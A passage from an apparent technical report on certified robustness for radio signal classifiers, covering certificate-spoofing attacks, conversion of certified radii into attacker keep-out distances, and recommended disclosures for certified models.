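A sound certificate can still mislead an operator who uses it to judge a received window. An attacker who transmits with enough power may push the window out of the certified region around the clean signal and deep into the region of another class. The classifier then assigns most noisy copies of the window to the wrong class, so the certifier correctly reports a large radius for an incorrect decision. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced this attack, known as certificate spoofing, in *Breaking certified defenses*, using large perturbations that are hard to notice in a photograph.

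Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that smaller perturbations can achieve the same result. At each step, their attack adjusts the perturbation to increase the loss over many noisy copies of the image, which gives the wrong class a clear majority. It changes only the parts of the image that most influence the network. They tested it on 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each setting. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks with σ = 0.25, nearly every attack succeeded when any wrong class counted, and more than 80% succeeded when the class was chosen in advance.

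In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. After a perturbation of length 4, the classifier certified the wrong class with a radius of 1.23. That is the largest radius that 1,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, so if Vo and colleagues used those settings, the classifier gave every noisy copy the wrong label. This does not contradict the original certificate, because the perturbation was ten times as long as the original radius.

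Spoofing requires a perturbation at least as long as the clean and spoofed radii combined, because certified regions with different labels cannot overlap. If the clean window has a radius equivalent to −28.8 dB and the attacker wants an equally large radius for the wrong class, the PSR must be at least −22.8 dB. Many published radio attacks use more power than that, but none of these spoofing studies tested radio signals, and the real minimum may be higher.

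Failed spoofing attempts can also do damage. When the permitted perturbation was too small to produce a certificate for the attacker's chosen class, the classifier often abstained, doing so in 84% of cases in one setting (perturbation length 2, σ = 0.5). For a receiver that must identify every signal, these abstentions amount to a denial of service.

The operator therefore cannot tell from a received window's radius whether someone has attacked it. *Position* (2025) points out that the certificate may describe the distance from a clean input to an error, from one error to another, or from an error back to the correct answer. To rule out spoofing, the operator needs separate evidence that the attacker's signal arrived with less power than the certificate covers, which a minimum distance between the attacker and the receiver can provide.

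### From a radius to a keep-out distance

Before converting the radius to a distance, the auditor should check that it uses the same norm as the attacker's limit. In Li's threat model, for example, an attacker can change each of 14 features by up to 0.05. The largest such change has a Euclidean norm of 0.05 × √14 = 0.187, so certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.05 does not cover this attacker. Li also reports results at the larger radius. A window of 128 I/Q samples has 256 values, so the factor is 16 instead of √14.

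For a limit on power, the link budget gives the distance beyond which the certificate covers the attacker:

d_a > d_s × √(P_a/P_s) × 10^(−PSR/20).

P and d are again the transmit powers and the distances from the receiver, and PSR is now the certified ratio. The earlier example had a 10 mW attacker and a 1 W transmitter at 1 km, with equal antennas and inverse-square loss. For the best case of −28.8 dB from smoothing with σ = 0.001, the attacker must stay more than

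1 km × 0.1 × 27.5 = 2.75 km

away. An attacker with a hundredth of the power thus has to stay almost three times as far from the receiver as the transmitter it wants to disrupt. The keep-out area covers about 24 square kilometres.

Other assumptions change the distance considerably:

| Assumption | Certified PSR | Keep-out distance |
|---|---|---|
| Window norm 0.088, 10,000 unanimous votes | −28.8 dB | 2.75 km |
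| The same, but 90% of copies agree | −36.8 dB | 6.9 km |
| Window norm 1, unanimous votes | −49.9 dB | 31 km |
| First row, with bursts 10 dB above mean power | −28.8 dB | 8.7 km |
| First row, with bursts and a 6.6 dB fading margin | −28.8 dB | 18.6 km |
| A certificate for −20 dB | −20 dB | 1.0 km |
| A certificate for −10 dB | −10 dB | 320 m |

The distance is more than eleven times as large if the windows have norm 1, even with the same σ and votes, so the auditor has to recalculate it from the measured norms.

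The keep-out distance is also proportional to d_s, so a receiver that has to identify a weak or distant transmitter needs a larger keep-out area. Several attackers must stay farther away than one, because their signals can arrive in phase. Two equal attackers at the same distance could double the amplitude, so each would have to stay twice as far away.

Steeper path loss can shorten the distance. If received power fell with the fourth power of distance for both transmitters, the 2.75 km would become 1.66 km. But an attacker transmitting from a hill or a drone may have a clear line of sight while buildings weaken the wanted signal. Unless someone has measured the site, it is safer to assume inverse-square loss for the attacker and the weakest expected level for the wanted signal.

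Every window has its own radius, so a keep-out distance is meaningful only with a certified accuracy. In the example, keeping attackers 5 km away corresponds to a PSR of −34 dB. The auditor converts that ratio into a radius for each test window and counts the correctly classified windows whose certified radius is at least that large. If these make up 35% of the test windows, the operator has a guarantee for that 35% against this attacker at 5 km or more.

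### What a report should disclose

Other people can repeat these checks only if a report on a certified radio model contains:

- the exact point in the receiver where the radius applies, and every step of gain control, filtering and rescaling before it
- the norm of the certificate, the norms of the windows, and whether the PSR refers to the whole window or only to the signal
- the noise level, the numbers of votes for choosing the class and for the bound, α, and any correction for the number of windows, or the constants and bounds behind a deterministic certificate
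- the shares of certified, correct but uncertified, wrong and abstained windows at each radius, for each modulation and signal-to-noise ratio
- the number format, hardware and software of the deployed model, the treatment of rounding, and the certifier's code
- the strongest attack tried against the certified model, including the shortest perturbation that succeeded
- the attacker's assumed mean and peak power, antenna gain and channel, with the resulting keep-out distance and the way the operator will enforce it
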